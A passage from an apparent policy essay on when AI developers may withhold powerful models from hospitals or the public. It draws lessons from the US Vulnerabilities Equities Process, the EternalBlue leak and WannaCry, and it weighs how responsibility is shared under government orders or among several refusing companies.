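The US government reviews some of its own secrets before anyone has sued over them. Its intelligence agencies look for flaws in common software to break into foreign targets' computers. An agency can keep using a flaw as long as the software's maker doesn't know about it, but everyone else who runs the software stays exposed. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide case by case whether to tell the maker.

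The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a security flaw the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in keeping it for the government's own use. Officials consider how much risk an unrepaired flaw would pose and how badly they need the intelligence it could provide. Schneier writes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) said the government disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws it found. A single flaw among the other 9 per cent can still do enormous damage.

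The NSA found a flaw in Windows sometime before 2014 and built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. It reportedly used the tool for five years (IBTimes UK, *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*). Some officials feared the damage the tool would do if it leaked and discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. But Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concludes that the agency seems to have put the flaw through the government's disclosure review only when it could no longer stop the tool from leaking. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the tool, and the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft but not the public.

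Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, including some in hospitals, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. The government published the charter of its review process that November, amid what The Washington Times (2017) described as growing concern about its hoarding of hacking tools.

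Many people had a chance to prevent this. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, its president, Brad Smith, accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility to respond, but he also pointed to customers who had not installed the repair after two months and to governments that stockpile flaws. The NSA's part combines the two kinds of harm that Ruth and Clara suffered. It kept the flaw secret for years, which left Windows users exposed to anyone else who found it. It also built a tool and failed to guard it, and the attackers used that tool. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2013, customers would have had about four years to install the repair.

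The government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws is a useful precedent for withheld models. It treats keeping a flaw secret as a decision that officials must justify, even though the government didn't write the faulty software. It also brings together agencies that want to use a flaw and agencies that want to repair it. A developer could similarly let representatives of hospitals and water companies help decide who gets access to a model. The process currently applies only to the government's own secrets, and private companies don't have to submit to it.

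The default in favour of disclosing software flaws does not carry over to model weights. When an agency reports a flaw, the maker can repair it, and the information becomes less useful to attackers as people install the repair. Publishing a model gives attackers a general ability that no single repair can remove. The closest equivalent to reporting a flaw is for the developer to run its model on widely used software and send the results to the makers. It can do this without selling access to the model, let alone publishing it.

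The number of flaws is also a difficulty, because officials could discuss each flaw when they had relatively few, but a strong model can find hundreds in a single product in a month. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the number of flaws AI will find requires changes to the government's process. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a separate programme to speed up the discovery and repair of flaws found by AI (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to repair first. If the programme works, a developer that withholds a model could report the flaws the model finds to it, and would have less excuse for keeping them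 secret.

### When the government orders it, or every company does it

If officials order a developer to cut off a hospital's access to a model, as the orders of June 2026 could have required, the officials take on most of the responsibility for what follows. The developer is responsible for what it can still lawfully decide, such as how much notice it gives and whether it passes on flaws the model has already found. It also can't put all the blame on an order it lobbied for, or one that required what it was about to do anyway.

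Responsibility is harder to assign when officials request that a model be withheld rather than order it. The US government's review system for new models is officially voluntary, but MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls or other measures. A developer under such pressure has some excuse, though a weaker one than a developer under a direct order. It should at least say publicly that officials asked it to withhold the model, because otherwise the people who lose access won't know whom to complain to. Suing would rarely help them, since American law largely shields federal agencies from claims over their policy judgements.

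Suppose that three companies each have a model that would have saved Clara, and all three turn her hospital away. Each refusal was necessary for her death, because she would have lived if any one of the companies had said yes. So a company would be wrong to say that its refusal made no difference because the others refused too.

The excuse works better for publication. If three companies publish equally dangerous models and Ruth dies after criminals use one of them to attack her hospital, no single release was necessary for her death, just as no single load of waste was necessary to poison Sally in Barry's example.

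Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI company can slow its own work but not the work of the others. One company would therefore struggle to keep a dangerous capability from the public, but it can help a hospital without anyone's agreement. A company might fairly object to doing all the work while its competitors do nothing. The three companies could address that by dividing the hospitals among themselves.

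The refusals might also have been right. If three companies separately studied the risk of giving hospitals access and all refused, their agreement is some evidence that the danger was real. That evidence is weaker if they relied on the same tests, or if all three would have lost money by granting access.
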